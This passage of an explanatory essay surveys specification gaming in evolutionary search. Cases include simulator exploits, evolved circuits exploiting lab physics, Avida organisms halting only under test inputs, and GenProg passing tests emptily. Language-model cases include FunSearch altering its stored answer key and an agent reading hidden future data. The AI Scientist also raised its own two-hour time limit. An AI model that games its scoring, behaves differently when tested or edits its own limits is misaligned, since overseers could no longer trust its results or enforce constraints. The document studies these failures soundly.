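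To fix this, Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game less predictable. The network assigns probabilities to what could happen next, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the game favors the most likely outcome. Suppose the network gives a monster a 5% chance of firing at some moment. Under the usual formula, a temperature of 0.5 cuts this to about 0.3%, a temperature of 0.1 cuts it to about one in six trillion, and a temperature of 1.15 raises it to about 7%. Ha and Schmidhuber evolved players at five temperatures and tested each in 100 games of the real Doom.

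| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores about 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820. Players with nearly perfect scores in the learned game did no better than random play in the real game, and the player that did best in the real game had a fairly modest score in the learned one.

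The top row shows a simpler failure than the vanishing fireballs. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never fire, whatever the player does. Every candidate survives, so selection cannot use the score to distinguish good players from bad ones. The search produces a useless result even though no player exploits the simulator's fault.

Higher temperatures make exploits less reliable, because a trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions fails when chance disturbs the sequence. But as the table shows, the best setting, 1.15, could be identified only by testing in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could do this easily. Researchers who build a learned model because the real system is slow, expensive or dangerous cannot test so freely, and Dharna and colleagues note that such learned environments are becoming more common.

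### Evolution as a way to find bugs

An exploit usually wastes the experimenter's run, but it also reveals a bug to whoever maintains the simulator. Schoenauer and his co-authors made the same argument about faults in scores in 1999, after their geological search had produced impossible rock formations.

Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed evolving rough solutions at the start of a software project, when developers still know little about the problem. Developers would learn from the evolved programs which inputs are difficult, what effect each requirement has and which design goals conflict. Lehman and colleagues write that later researchers recognized Feldt's papers as important early work toward search-based software engineering, which uses evolutionary and similar searches to test and design software.

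In search-based testing, the tester sets out to find failures and scores each input by how close it comes to causing one. Suppose a program misbehaves only when a 32-bit input equals one particular value. A random guess has about one chance in four billion of hitting it. If the tester scores each input by its distance from the value the program compares it with, a search can approach that value step by step. Sims's and Feldt's searches, by contrast, found bugs while optimizing for something else.

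Accidental debugging is less thorough than the stories may suggest, because selection only brings out errors that raise the score. If Sims's first integrator had drained energy from fast movements instead of adding it, the swimmers would have evolved to move slowly, and Sims might well have concluded that slow strokes are best in water. Such errors distort results without producing anything strange enough to notice.

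An exploit shows that something is wrong but not where. Feldt searched the evolutionary algorithm for bugs before he suspected the simulator, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues could describe what happened in Q\*bert but not explain it. Finding the cause takes ordinary debugging. The evolved candidate helps mainly by reproducing the failure on demand, though the Q\*bert player reproduced it in only 8 of 30 games.

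Lehman and colleagues advise researchers who evolve in simulation to watch their solutions regularly and check that they are valid and reasonable. Researchers can also score the finished candidates in an environment with different faults, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with the real game. A second physics engine, or the same engine with a much shorter time step, would have exposed the vibrating soft robots, since their gait depended on the long time step. Evolving directly on physical hardware avoids simulator errors, but evolved circuits exploited unplanned features of the laboratory instead.

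## What did evolved circuits take from the laboratory around them?

Most of the searches described so far ran inside a simulator or a game, so they could exploit only what was in the code. Some researchers instead build each candidate circuit on a real chip and measure what it does. The genomes are still strings of bits in a computer, so Lehman and colleagues count this work as digital evolution.

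The usual chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which contains a grid of cells. Each cell can perform a simple logical operation, such as outputting a 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and can pass signals to its neighbors. Bits loaded into the chip's memory set every cell's operation and connections, so a computer can turn the chip into a new circuit within seconds. An evolutionary search can use those bits directly as the genome.

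The cells are made of transistors, whose voltages vary continuously. A cell's output settles at one of two levels, representing 1 and 0, only if its inputs stay constant for long enough. Engineers therefore usually add a clock, a regular signal that synchronizes the cells, so that they can ignore the underlying physics. But if the fitness function measures only the circuit's output, selection doesn't favor circuits that follow this convention.

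### A tone detector without a clock

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what evolution could do without the convention. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997), he describes evolving a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Its output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

The chip had 64 by 64 cells, but Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through one cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a path through all 100 cells would delay it by less than 500 nanoseconds. The slow tone stays high for about 500,000 nanoseconds at a time and the fast one for about 50,000. Many people thought the task was impossible.

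Thompson used a fairly standard genetic algorithm with a population of 50 and an average of 2.7 mutations per genome. To score a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones.

A useless circuit that copied its input to its output could earn points because the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two tones, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson corrected the score by weighting the two averages so that copying scored zero.

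Evolution ran for 5,000 generations, and its 250,000 tests took two to three weeks at five seconds each. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 2,550, the best circuit's output had waveforms that, Thompson wrote, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and the final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts.

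To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program fix the outputs of randomly chosen cells at a constant 0 or 1, and undo the change whenever performance dropped. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of them had no connected path through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. He suggested that they influenced their neighbors through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

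The circuit also depended on temperature. During evolution the chip's temperature varied by about 10 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the frequency at which the output switched moved up or down. Outside that range, the output began to flicker for one of the tones.

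He then loaded the final population onto a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, evolution had restored perfect performance.

Thompson had deliberately let evolution freely use the silicon's physical behavior, so the circuits' dependence on physics was less surprising than the form it took.

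### What later analysis explained

Some popular accounts of Thompson's experiment exaggerate or misstate it. In a comment on Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012), a reader quotes a version in which five cells had no connection to the rest and disabling any one of them stopped the chip from telling the tones apart. In Thompson's own results, holding the output of one of the gray cells in the top left corner constant caused only stray pulses or a short delay. One gray cell, at the bottom right, did matter a great deal, because two working connections ran through it, although nothing used its own output. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* describes a chip of only ten by ten cells, but Thompson used about 2% of a much larger one.

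The journalist Davidson reported in *Creatures from primordial silicone* that Thompson did not know how the circuit worked. This was true at first, but Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later explained much of it. They monitored the chip's power consumption, routed internal signals to an outside pin, and built a detector for very short pulses. All the evidence showed that the circuit was inactive while its input was high. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output was correct for the length of the pulse that had just ended.

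Thompson and Layzell traced this to three groups of cells. When a pulse ends, the first group starts to oscillate, and the pattern of its first 100 nanoseconds or so depends on how long the pulse lasted. The other two groups turn that brief difference into a steady output, which requires exact delays along the connections from the first group. The gray cells all lie on or next to those connections. When they varied the delays in a simulation, the effect resembled that of interfering with the gray cells, so the gray cells probably fine-tune the timing.

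They ruled out hidden activity, self-heating and other causes, but could not establish how an inactive circuit retains a trace of the pulse's length. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behavior, so it seems specific to that kind of FPGA. Their best guess was that a tiny, unintended capacitance in the chip's structure slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. The circuit also worked on another chip of the same model, but less well.

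### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

Layzell's own experiments produced a stranger case, which he described with Jon Bird in 2002. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted to do without them.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe the "evolvable motherboard" Layzell used, a circuit board with a triangular grid of electronic switches. Researchers plug in components, in this case ten transistors, and the genome determines which switches connect them. Like Thompson, Layzell scored the physical circuit.

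Transistors oscillate only under precise conditions, which random wiring almost never creates. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and evolution could not get started. He therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|).

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *f_min* and *f_max* are the lowest and highest frequencies measured during the test, and *k* is a constant. The fraction rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards a frequency close to the target. Below 60 Hz, the score depended only on *a*.

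The equipment took 20 measurements at intervals of 100 microseconds, so each test covered 2 milliseconds. These illustrative signals, all averaging 25 kHz, show how much a short test can hide:

| Signal during the test | f_min / f_max | Share of the available frequency points |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at 25 kHz | 1.00 | 100% |
| Drifts between 24 and 26 kHz | 0.92 | 92% |
| Swings between 5 and 45 kHz | 0.11 | 11% |

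A signal that swings widely over a second may drift only slightly in 2 milliseconds, and so score nearly as high as a true oscillator.

Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also had high scores, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak, at 10 to 50 millivolts, and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals stayed steady enough during each test to score well.

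These circuits could evolve because the fitness function rewarded any output, which made amplifying noise worthwhile before any circuit could oscillate. The frequency terms then rewarded a suitable signal regardless of its source. A longer test would probably have exposed the fluctuations, but testing each circuit for a full second would have made the search more than a hundred times slower, since setting up a circuit took less than a millisecond and letting the equipment settle took another five.

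A receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The circuits used the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand near, and fell again if that person was connected to earth.

Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird as saying that a single mutation had probably made the reception possible. "Radio" is a loose description, since the circuits amplified stray signals and the task didn't require them to extract a broadcast. But they did use a feature of the room that nobody had provided as an input.

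Some of the working circuits depended on their surroundings. In earlier experiments, certain circuits worked only with the oscilloscope plugged in, because they used it as a path to 0 volts. Layzell checked this by simulating one with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place, and the simulated circuit worked. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Reloading such a circuit made it work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a leftover charge.

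### Repeating the work on modern chips

For about two decades, few people could check Thompson's results on new hardware, because the manufacturer, Xilinx, discontinued his type of chip and FPGA makers stopped documenting how the configuration bits map onto the circuit. Engineers later worked out this mapping for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used that chip to evolve a circuit that produces a set number of pulses per second, one of Thompson's earlier tasks. They scored each circuit by how close its pulse count over one second came to the target. The best circuit hit the target, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and in later measurements the count was off by up to 100 pulses per second. Like Layzell's score, theirs was a poor measure of whether the signal was regular.

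They then loaded the same circuit onto three other chips of the same model. It gave no output on two of them and ran at about 30 kHz on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. Normal behavior returned as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start working.

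Some of this variation comes from the chips alone. A simple oscillator that the team designed by hand ran at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz on four chips, a spread of about 6%. Conventional digital designs leave a margin for such differences, but scoring circuits on a single chip does not favor those that leave one.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports successfully repeating the tone experiment on an iCE40, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as earlier approaches. Speed matters because one experiment can need 250,000 reconfigurations. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan calculated in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022) that shortening the configuration files could save more than 11 hours on an experiment of that size.

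### Evolving for more than one laboratory

To evolve circuits that would work on more than one chip, Thompson proposed varying the conditions during evolution. He planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. Because the chips would run in parallel, the search would be no slower. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) developed the idea. Whitley and colleagues describe the apparatus, which Thompson named the Evolvatron, as an attempt to make circuits more robust by exposing them to controlled conditions as they evolved.

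Thompson had applied the same principle to broken components in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*. He proposed making fault tolerance part of the task, instead of adding spare parts, and tested the approach on an evolved robot controller. Tech Briefs describes a different approach that engineers have considered for space electronics. When extreme heat or cold degrades a circuit, they would run evolution again on the spot to find a configuration that works.

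Varying the conditions helps only with the conditions the experimenter varies. Thompson warned that success was uncertain because no experiment could include every combination of conditions. His list also included only factors that engineers already know affect chips. If all ten chips were in one room, a circuit that relied on radio signals from the same computers might work on all of them.

Layzell had anticipated one stray signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply. He set the 60 Hz limit in his score so that no circuit could earn frequency points by picking up that hum. The limit did not exclude the computers' signals, which were well above it.

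Bird and Layzell argue that such unplanned sensors are practically impossible in simulation, because the programmer must specify in advance how a device can interact with its surroundings. This overstates the difference a little, since Sims's swimmers drew energy from a numerical error in their simulator. But people can inspect a simulator's finite code and rerun it exactly, whereas a laboratory has no complete list of what might affect a circuit, and nobody could have known beforehand that the soldering iron would matter.

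The same freedom has benefits. Thompson's circuit did its job with 32 cells, no clock and no external parts, and he thought it reasonable to say that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon. Forcing evolved circuits to follow conventional rules makes them easier to understand, but Bird and Layzell point out that it also gives up any advantages of the unusual designs. They compare their radio with a device that Gordon Pask, a British cybernetics researcher, demonstrated in 1958. Pask passed current through a metal salt solution, in which metal threads grew between electrodes, and he increased the current whenever he liked the result. In about half a day, the threads had grown into a structure that could tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

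## How did evolved programs come to pass tests without doing the task?

Layzell's radio receivers scored well because a 2-millisecond test was too short to show how much their signal fluctuated. Software tests have gaps too, because people usually write them to catch the mistakes human programmers make. An evolved program can pass such a test without attempting the task.

### An empty list has nothing out of order

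MIT Lincoln Labs tried the program-repair system GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a variant that passed the tests by always returning an empty list. Lehman and colleagues, who include GenProg developers Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, describe the case.

A test of this kind compares each number with the one before it. Suppose the program has to sort 3, 1, 2:

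| Output | Is any number smaller than the one before it? | Are these the numbers from the input? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes |
| 3, 1, 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0 | No | No |
| 7 | No | No |
| Nothing | No | No |

A correct sort needs a "no" in the middle column and a "yes" in the last one, but the tests covered only the middle column. A programmer repairing a sorting routine does not throw the numbers away, so the people who wrote the tests had little reason to check whether a program had done so.

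The shortcut was also easy to reach. A single change that makes a program stop early may be enough to produce an empty list, whereas a repair needs the right change in the right place. If the faulty program passed eight of ten tests, a program that returned an empty list would pass all ten, scoring higher than any partial repair and as high as a fully correct program.

In another experiment, programs scored better the closer their output came to the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores. The researchers read the code and saw that these programs were still broken. One program had deleted all the text files when it ran, and with the files missing, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and the rest of the population.

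Selection probably had little to do with the deletion of the files. Krcah's poles grew longer because each longer pole scored higher than the others, but the program that deleted the files gained no advantage, since the other programs got perfect scores too. One stray instruction in one program was enough to make the scores useless for telling good programs from bad ones, as in the learned version of Doom where the monsters never fired.

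In another project, to prevent runaway computation, researchers limited the processor time each program could use. GenProg then evolved programs that slept forever, which never reached the limit because a sleeping program does no computing. These programs also never returned an answer, so they presumably gained by avoiding the limit rather than by passing tests. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them.

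Lehman and colleagues report that in all these cases the researchers changed the scoring or banned certain behavior, and eventually got programs that were actually repaired.

### Networks that ignored the food

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were studying catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that learns a new task loses what it learned before. They evolved networks whose connections could change during a network's lifetime. Each network met a set of objects several times and chose whether to eat them, receiving a reward for food and a punishment for poison. In every generation the computer chose at random which objects were poisonous, so that the networks could not inherit the answers and would have to learn them.

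According to Lehman and colleagues, the researchers were surprised to find that high-scoring networks had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input. These networks chose correctly without receiving the information needed to tell one object from another.

Food and poison had always alternated. A network could therefore eat one item and refuse the next, whatever they were, by reversing its most recent reward. The researchers had stopped networks from relying on knowledge stored in the genome, but had left this pattern in the order of the items.

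The trick could even score better than learning. Suppose two kinds of food and two kinds of poison each appear five times, for 20 choices in all. A network with a perfect memory still has to guess the first time it meets each object, and it guesses wrong on about two of the four.

| Strategy | Correct choices when food and poison alternate | Correct choices in random order, on average |
|---|---|---|
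| Learns each object perfectly | About 18 of 20 | About 18 of 20 |
| Alternates between eating and refusing | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

In this example, alternation scores higher than perfect learning, so selection would favor alternation even in a population that had already evolved to learn. Randomizing the order solved the problem, as expected from the last column.

The trick could also have led to a false conclusion about forgetting, because a network that stores nothing about the objects would look from its score alone like one that remembers everything.

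### Playing dead in Avida

Charles Ofria, who directed the Digital Evolution Laboratory at Michigan State University, was using Avida to study how organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms can adapt by performing the rewarded tasks on numbers they receive as input. They can also become robust, so that mutations do less damage to their offspring.

Robustness to mutation can matter more than copying speed. Suppose one organism makes ten copies of itself in the time a rival makes six, and mutations ruin 70% of the fast organism's copies but only 30% of the slow one's. The fast organism leaves three working offspring, and the slow one leaves about four.

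Ofria wanted to study robustness without the effect of tasks, so he tried to stop replication rates from rising. He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent in this test.

Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment gave every organism the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Because they appeared not to replicate at all in the test, the system let them through. In the main population, they performed tasks and copied themselves quickly.

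The halt protected later mutations as well as the one that came with it. An organism that stops on the test's inputs passes that trait on, so its descendants can gain any number of new abilities without showing them in the test.

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs, drawn from the same distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates still rose because the organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of skipping it during the test and passing, and it then copied itself faster afterwards.

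Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms made use of randomness but don't explain how. The randomness could have come from the random inputs. For example, an organism that does a task only when the first number it reads is even follows a fixed rule, but its behavior still varies unpredictably from one test to the next.

In the end, Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage and, as the population ran, removed any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. This worked because a single lucky test result could no longer protect a fast-replicating lineage.

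The story rests on the account of Ofria, a co-author of the 2018 collection. In a shorter version he told Discover magazine (2005), the organisms identify the test by its numbers and "play dead". There they stop processing numbers, whereas in the 2018 version they stop replicating. Either behavior would get them through the test. The 2005 version also leaves out the random inputs and the final fix.

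Dharna and colleagues credit the discovery to a 2001 paper that Ofria co-wrote. Its abstract describes a different experiment, which compared populations at two mutation rates, and does not mention eliminating improved mutants. Ofria's two accounts give no figures for how much replication rates rose or how many populations evolved the trick. However, the accounts agree on how it worked, and each step follows plausibly from the last.

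### Why doing a task half the time pays

A simplified model, which is not Ofria's, shows why the random inputs were not enough. Suppose an organism does a rewarded task with probability p each time it has the chance. The system eliminates it if it does the task during its one test, so it passes with probability 1 − p. After that it collects a fraction p of the full speed bonus. Its expected gain, as a share of the full bonus, is

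p × (1 − p).

Here is the result for 1,000 mutants at each value of p:

| Chance of doing the task | Mutants that pass | Share of the bonus each survivor gets | Expected gain per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 750 | 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 500 | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 250 | 75% | 19% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Organisms that never do the task are safe but gain nothing, and organisms that always do it die. The gain is greatest when the probability p of doing the task is one half, where the slope of the gain curve, 1 − 2p, is zero.

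Testing each mutant repeatedly would reduce the gain without removing it. If an organism has to avoid the task in n tests, it passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the value of p that maximizes its expected gain falls to 1/(n + 1). With ten tests, an organism does best by performing the task about one time in eleven, and its expected gain drops from 25% of the bonus to about 3.5%.

The model leaves out later generations. Ofria's system ran a test only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of a survivor went untested. If mutations are rare, a lineage that does the task 90% of the time has trouble passing the test but eventually outgrows one that does it half the time.

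If almost every offspring carries a mutation, each generation has to pass again. Let b be the number of extra offspring that the task brings for each one an organism would otherwise leave. The lineage then grows each generation by a factor of

(1 − p) × (1 + bp),

compared with 1 for a lineage that never does the task. If the task doubles the number of offspring, b is 1 and no value of p does better than never doing it. If the task multiplies offspring by ten, b is 9, the best p is about 0.44, and the lineage grows 2.8 times as fast as its cautious rivals. So under constant testing, the trick works only for tasks with large rewards, and the best p approaches one half as the reward grows.

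### When a language model writes the mutations

Systems in which a language model writes the variants have passed tests emptily in ways that closely resemble the older cases.

Like the program that deleted its target files, FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, tampered with what it was scored against. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the scoring code compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in the computer's memory. FunSearch found that answer and altered it to make it easier to match. Other programs changed their own input data or returned a type of number that the scoring code was not written to handle.

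Novikov thinks that evolving executable code is especially prone to such exploits, probably more so than evolving a more restricted kind of object. In Axelrod's work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, every 70-bit genome encoded a list of moves, which could not tamper with the scoring. A program that runs on the same machine as its scorer may be able to do so, unless the researchers isolate the two.

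A language model can also serve as the judge, which can introduce new kinds of error. ACES, a system by Pourcel and colleagues, generates programming puzzles that require different combinations of ten skills. It uses a version of MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best candidate found for each combination of chosen features. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution for a target set of skills. After the system checks that the code works, another model labels the skills the puzzle requires, and that label determines where the puzzle goes in the archive.

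In one experiment, Pourcel and colleagues started the archive with only three puzzles. The model that wrote new puzzles began to put detailed comments at the top of its code, listing skills such as tree traversal as required even when the code was a simple, unrelated script. The labeling model then assigned the skills listed in the comments. Most of the archive filled up, and the system appeared to be producing a wide range of sophisticated puzzles.

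The design of the archive made this easy. If each of the ten skills is either present or absent, the archive has 1,024 places, and three starting puzzles leave at least 1,021 of them empty. A mislabeled puzzle that lands in an empty place doesn't have to beat another puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues fixed the problem by showing the labeling model only the code, without the comments.

Rainbow Teaming also uses MAP-Elites, to find prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers so that developers can correct the weakness. Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that the first version scored each prompt by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the model's answer was unsafe. The search produced prompts so unlike ordinary text that the classifier misclassified safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that did not work.

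The team switched to a judge that compares answers with each other, which Samvelyan says proved more resilient. An archive full of false successes would make the model under test look less safe than it was, because of failures that nobody could reproduce.

The most recent case comes from *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026), which compared three systems in which a language model repeatedly improves a program. One was the paper's own adaptation of Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In it, a model edits a program during one long session and keeps only the changes that raise the score, so it is roughly an evolutionary search with a population of one.

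One task was to run a computing job before a deadline as cheaply as possible. At each step, the program chooses between cheap machines that the provider can take away at any time, expensive machines that stay available, and waiting. The task is hard because the program doesn't know when the cheap machines will be available. During development, the adapted Autoresearch produced a program that read the full record of future availability from inside the simulator.

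The score is the cost in dollars with a minus sign. The starting program scored −96.5, the best legitimate program −87.6, and the program that read the future −85.4. Borthwick and colleagues describe this as far better than any legitimate program, but it is only about 2.5% cheaper than the best one. Krcah's falling creatures were easy to notice because they scored nearly ten times higher than before, whereas a 2.5% improvement looks like ordinary progress.

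Borthwick and colleagues did not see the exploit in more than 20 preliminary runs of the two other systems. They suggest that the risk is greatest when a model has access to tools and explores freely in a single session. That is plausible, but one exploit is weak evidence for it. RoboPhD gave its model the same kind of tools, and the comparison did not vary session length independently. The team redesigned the interface in response to the exploit so that programs could no longer reach the simulator's internal data.

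### Behavior that looks deceptive

These cases are hard to describe without words like "cheating" and "lying". Ofria told Discover about his organisms as if they had discussed the matter, and Dharna and colleagues write of the organisms' "understanding of the test". But each organism was a string of simple instructions, and neither account requires it to represent a test, an experimenter or a reason to hide.

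Selection is enough to explain the result. Suppose 1,000 mutants each acquire an ability that speeds up copying. In 999 of them, the ability works on any input. The last one, through an accident in its code, also stops when it reads the particular numbers the test uses. The test eliminates the other 999. The survivor copies itself faster than anything else in the population, and its descendants take over.

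Eventually, every organism in the population stopped replicating while it was being tested and replicated faster afterwards. The organisms evolved this behavior without planning it, because Ofria's procedure removed every mutant whose improvement showed up in the test and left those whose improvement did not.

After Ofria changed the test, the population adapted, but this did not require any individual organism to adapt. An organism whose code responded to the old numbers could not work out what the new ones meant. Random inputs helped for a time, as one would expect if the old trick had stopped working, and the new behavior could then spread as fresh mutations arose. An organism that understood the purpose of the test could have adjusted within its own lifetime, but neither account describes one that did.

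Whether this counts as deception depends on the definition. If deception requires an intention to create a false belief, the organisms did not deceive anyone. Biologists often use the word more loosely, for traits that work by misleading another creature, such as the wasp-like stripes of a harmless hoverfly. The Avida organisms were deceptive in that sense, as are evolved robots that signal falsely.

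The same reasoning applies to systems that learn from human judgment. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to learn to grasp objects, trained by people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People saw the hand from a single camera angle and rewarded clips that looked like grasping, so the training process could produce this behavior without any information about what they believed.

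The explanation is less clear for language models, because they are trained on human writing that includes many descriptions of tests, rules and excuses. Dharna and colleagues say that the puzzle writer in ACES was lying about the skills its puzzles used. But the model may have been imitating programmers, who commonly put a description at the top of their code. The system had asked for a puzzle that used certain skills, so a model imitating this habit would list those skills whether or not the code used them, and the archive would keep the result.

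Selection among random accidents explains less in other cases. The AI Scientist, a system by Lu and colleagues that uses language models to run whole machine learning studies, had a two-hour limit for each experiment. After one experiment ran over, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. The model produced this change directly in response to the failure, without competition among variants, so a full explanation has to account for how the model treated the limit. It worked around the limit but didn't hide the change, which the researchers could read in the code.

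A system can also recognize a test without exploiting it. Dharna and colleagues compare Ofria's organisms with Claude 3 Opus, a language model that Anthropic tested in 2024 by hiding one sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of unrelated documents. The model found the sentence and answered the question, then added that somebody might have inserted it as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. It gained nothing by saying so. The Avida organisms gained a great deal from exploiting their test but produced no such remarks, so anyone looking only for stated suspicion would have flagged the harmless case and missed the other.

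## Which unforeseen solutions turned out to be valid?

A result that looks too good may come from a fault in the score, the simulator or the test, as it did in Ofria's experiment with Avida. But sometimes researchers look for a fault and find that the evolved candidate completed the task and their own expectation was wrong.

### A program with too few rules

Babak Hodjat was testing EC-Star, a platform that spreads genetic programming over many computers, on a standard problem called the multiplexer. A multiplexer uses its address bits to choose which data bit to output. In the 11-input version, three address bits select one of eight data bits, so the address 110, binary for 6, selects data bit 6.

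The evolved programs were lists of rules, and some had fewer rules than the task seemed to require. Hodjat's team suspected an error in the fitness calculation, so they ran one of these programs on every possible input, and it gave the right answer every time.

Lehman and colleagues explain that the program relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluated its rules. They do not print the rules, but a three-input multiplexer shows how order can save some. Suppose the output should equal B when A is 0, and C when A is 1. If each rule has to be correct on its own, the task takes four rules, one for each value of B and one for each value of C. If the engine works down the list and stops at the first rule that applies, three are enough:

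1. If A = 0 and B = 1, output 1.
2. If A = 1 and C = 1, output 1.
3. Output 0.

| A | B | C | Correct output | First rule that applies | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Rule 3 needs no conditions because the engine reaches it only when rules 1 and 2 do not apply. With 11 inputs, the same trick would cut 16 rules to 9. The saving depends on the engine checking the rules in this order. An engine that started with rule 3 would always output 0, which is right for only four of the eight input combinations. Thompson's tone detector similarly depended on its chip.

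Testing a solution on every possible input settles whether it is valid, because the inputs define the whole task. Shahrzad and Hodjat (2015), in *Tackling the Boolean Multiplexer Function Using a Highly Distributed Genetic Programming System*, ran EC-Star on the 11-input version, which has 2,048 possible inputs. *Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023) uses the same problem and gives the size of its search space as about 10^616. No search could cover that space, but fully checking one candidate takes only 2,048 tests.

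### Counting 127 steps

Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, used Avida to study how organisms evolve to use memory. Each organism lived alone on a grid with a trail of nutrient cells, some of which carried a cue to turn left or right. It could sense only the cell it was in. Each net step along the trail doubled the bonus that sped up its code, so one step off the trail halved the bonus.

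Nothing marked the end of the trail, so the researchers thought the best possible organism would take one step too many, sense an empty cell and stop. Organisms in several of their experiments evolved to do this. But in one of 50 populations, an organism earned the full bonus on some trails without stepping into an empty cell.

Lehman and colleagues describe this organism as stopping exactly at the trail's end, which simplifies what Grabowski and colleagues found. On the two trails with only left turns, the organism took one step too many, as expected. On the two with only right turns, it counted 127 steps, then turned around and went back along the trail without penalty.

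The counter was a loop of 16 instructions that started a number in the organism's memory at 1, raised it by 1 with each step, and ended when it reached 128. The value 128 came from an instruction that stores its own position in the genome. Around generation 9,625, a mutation inserted an instruction earlier in the genome, which moved the storing instruction to position 128. The organism with this mutation was the first in its line to complete both kinds of trail.

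The right-turn trails were 132 and 133 cells long, and each had exactly 127 steps after its third turn. Grabowski and colleagues had not planned this regularity and infer that the counter adapted to it.

The researchers confirmed the mechanism by tracing the organism's execution instruction by instruction and by replacing each instruction in turn with one that does nothing, to see which ones mattered. They also lengthened a familiar right-turn trail, and the organism turned back before the new end, as a step counter would. On a new left-turn trail, it turned the wrong way at the first turn and never finished copying itself.

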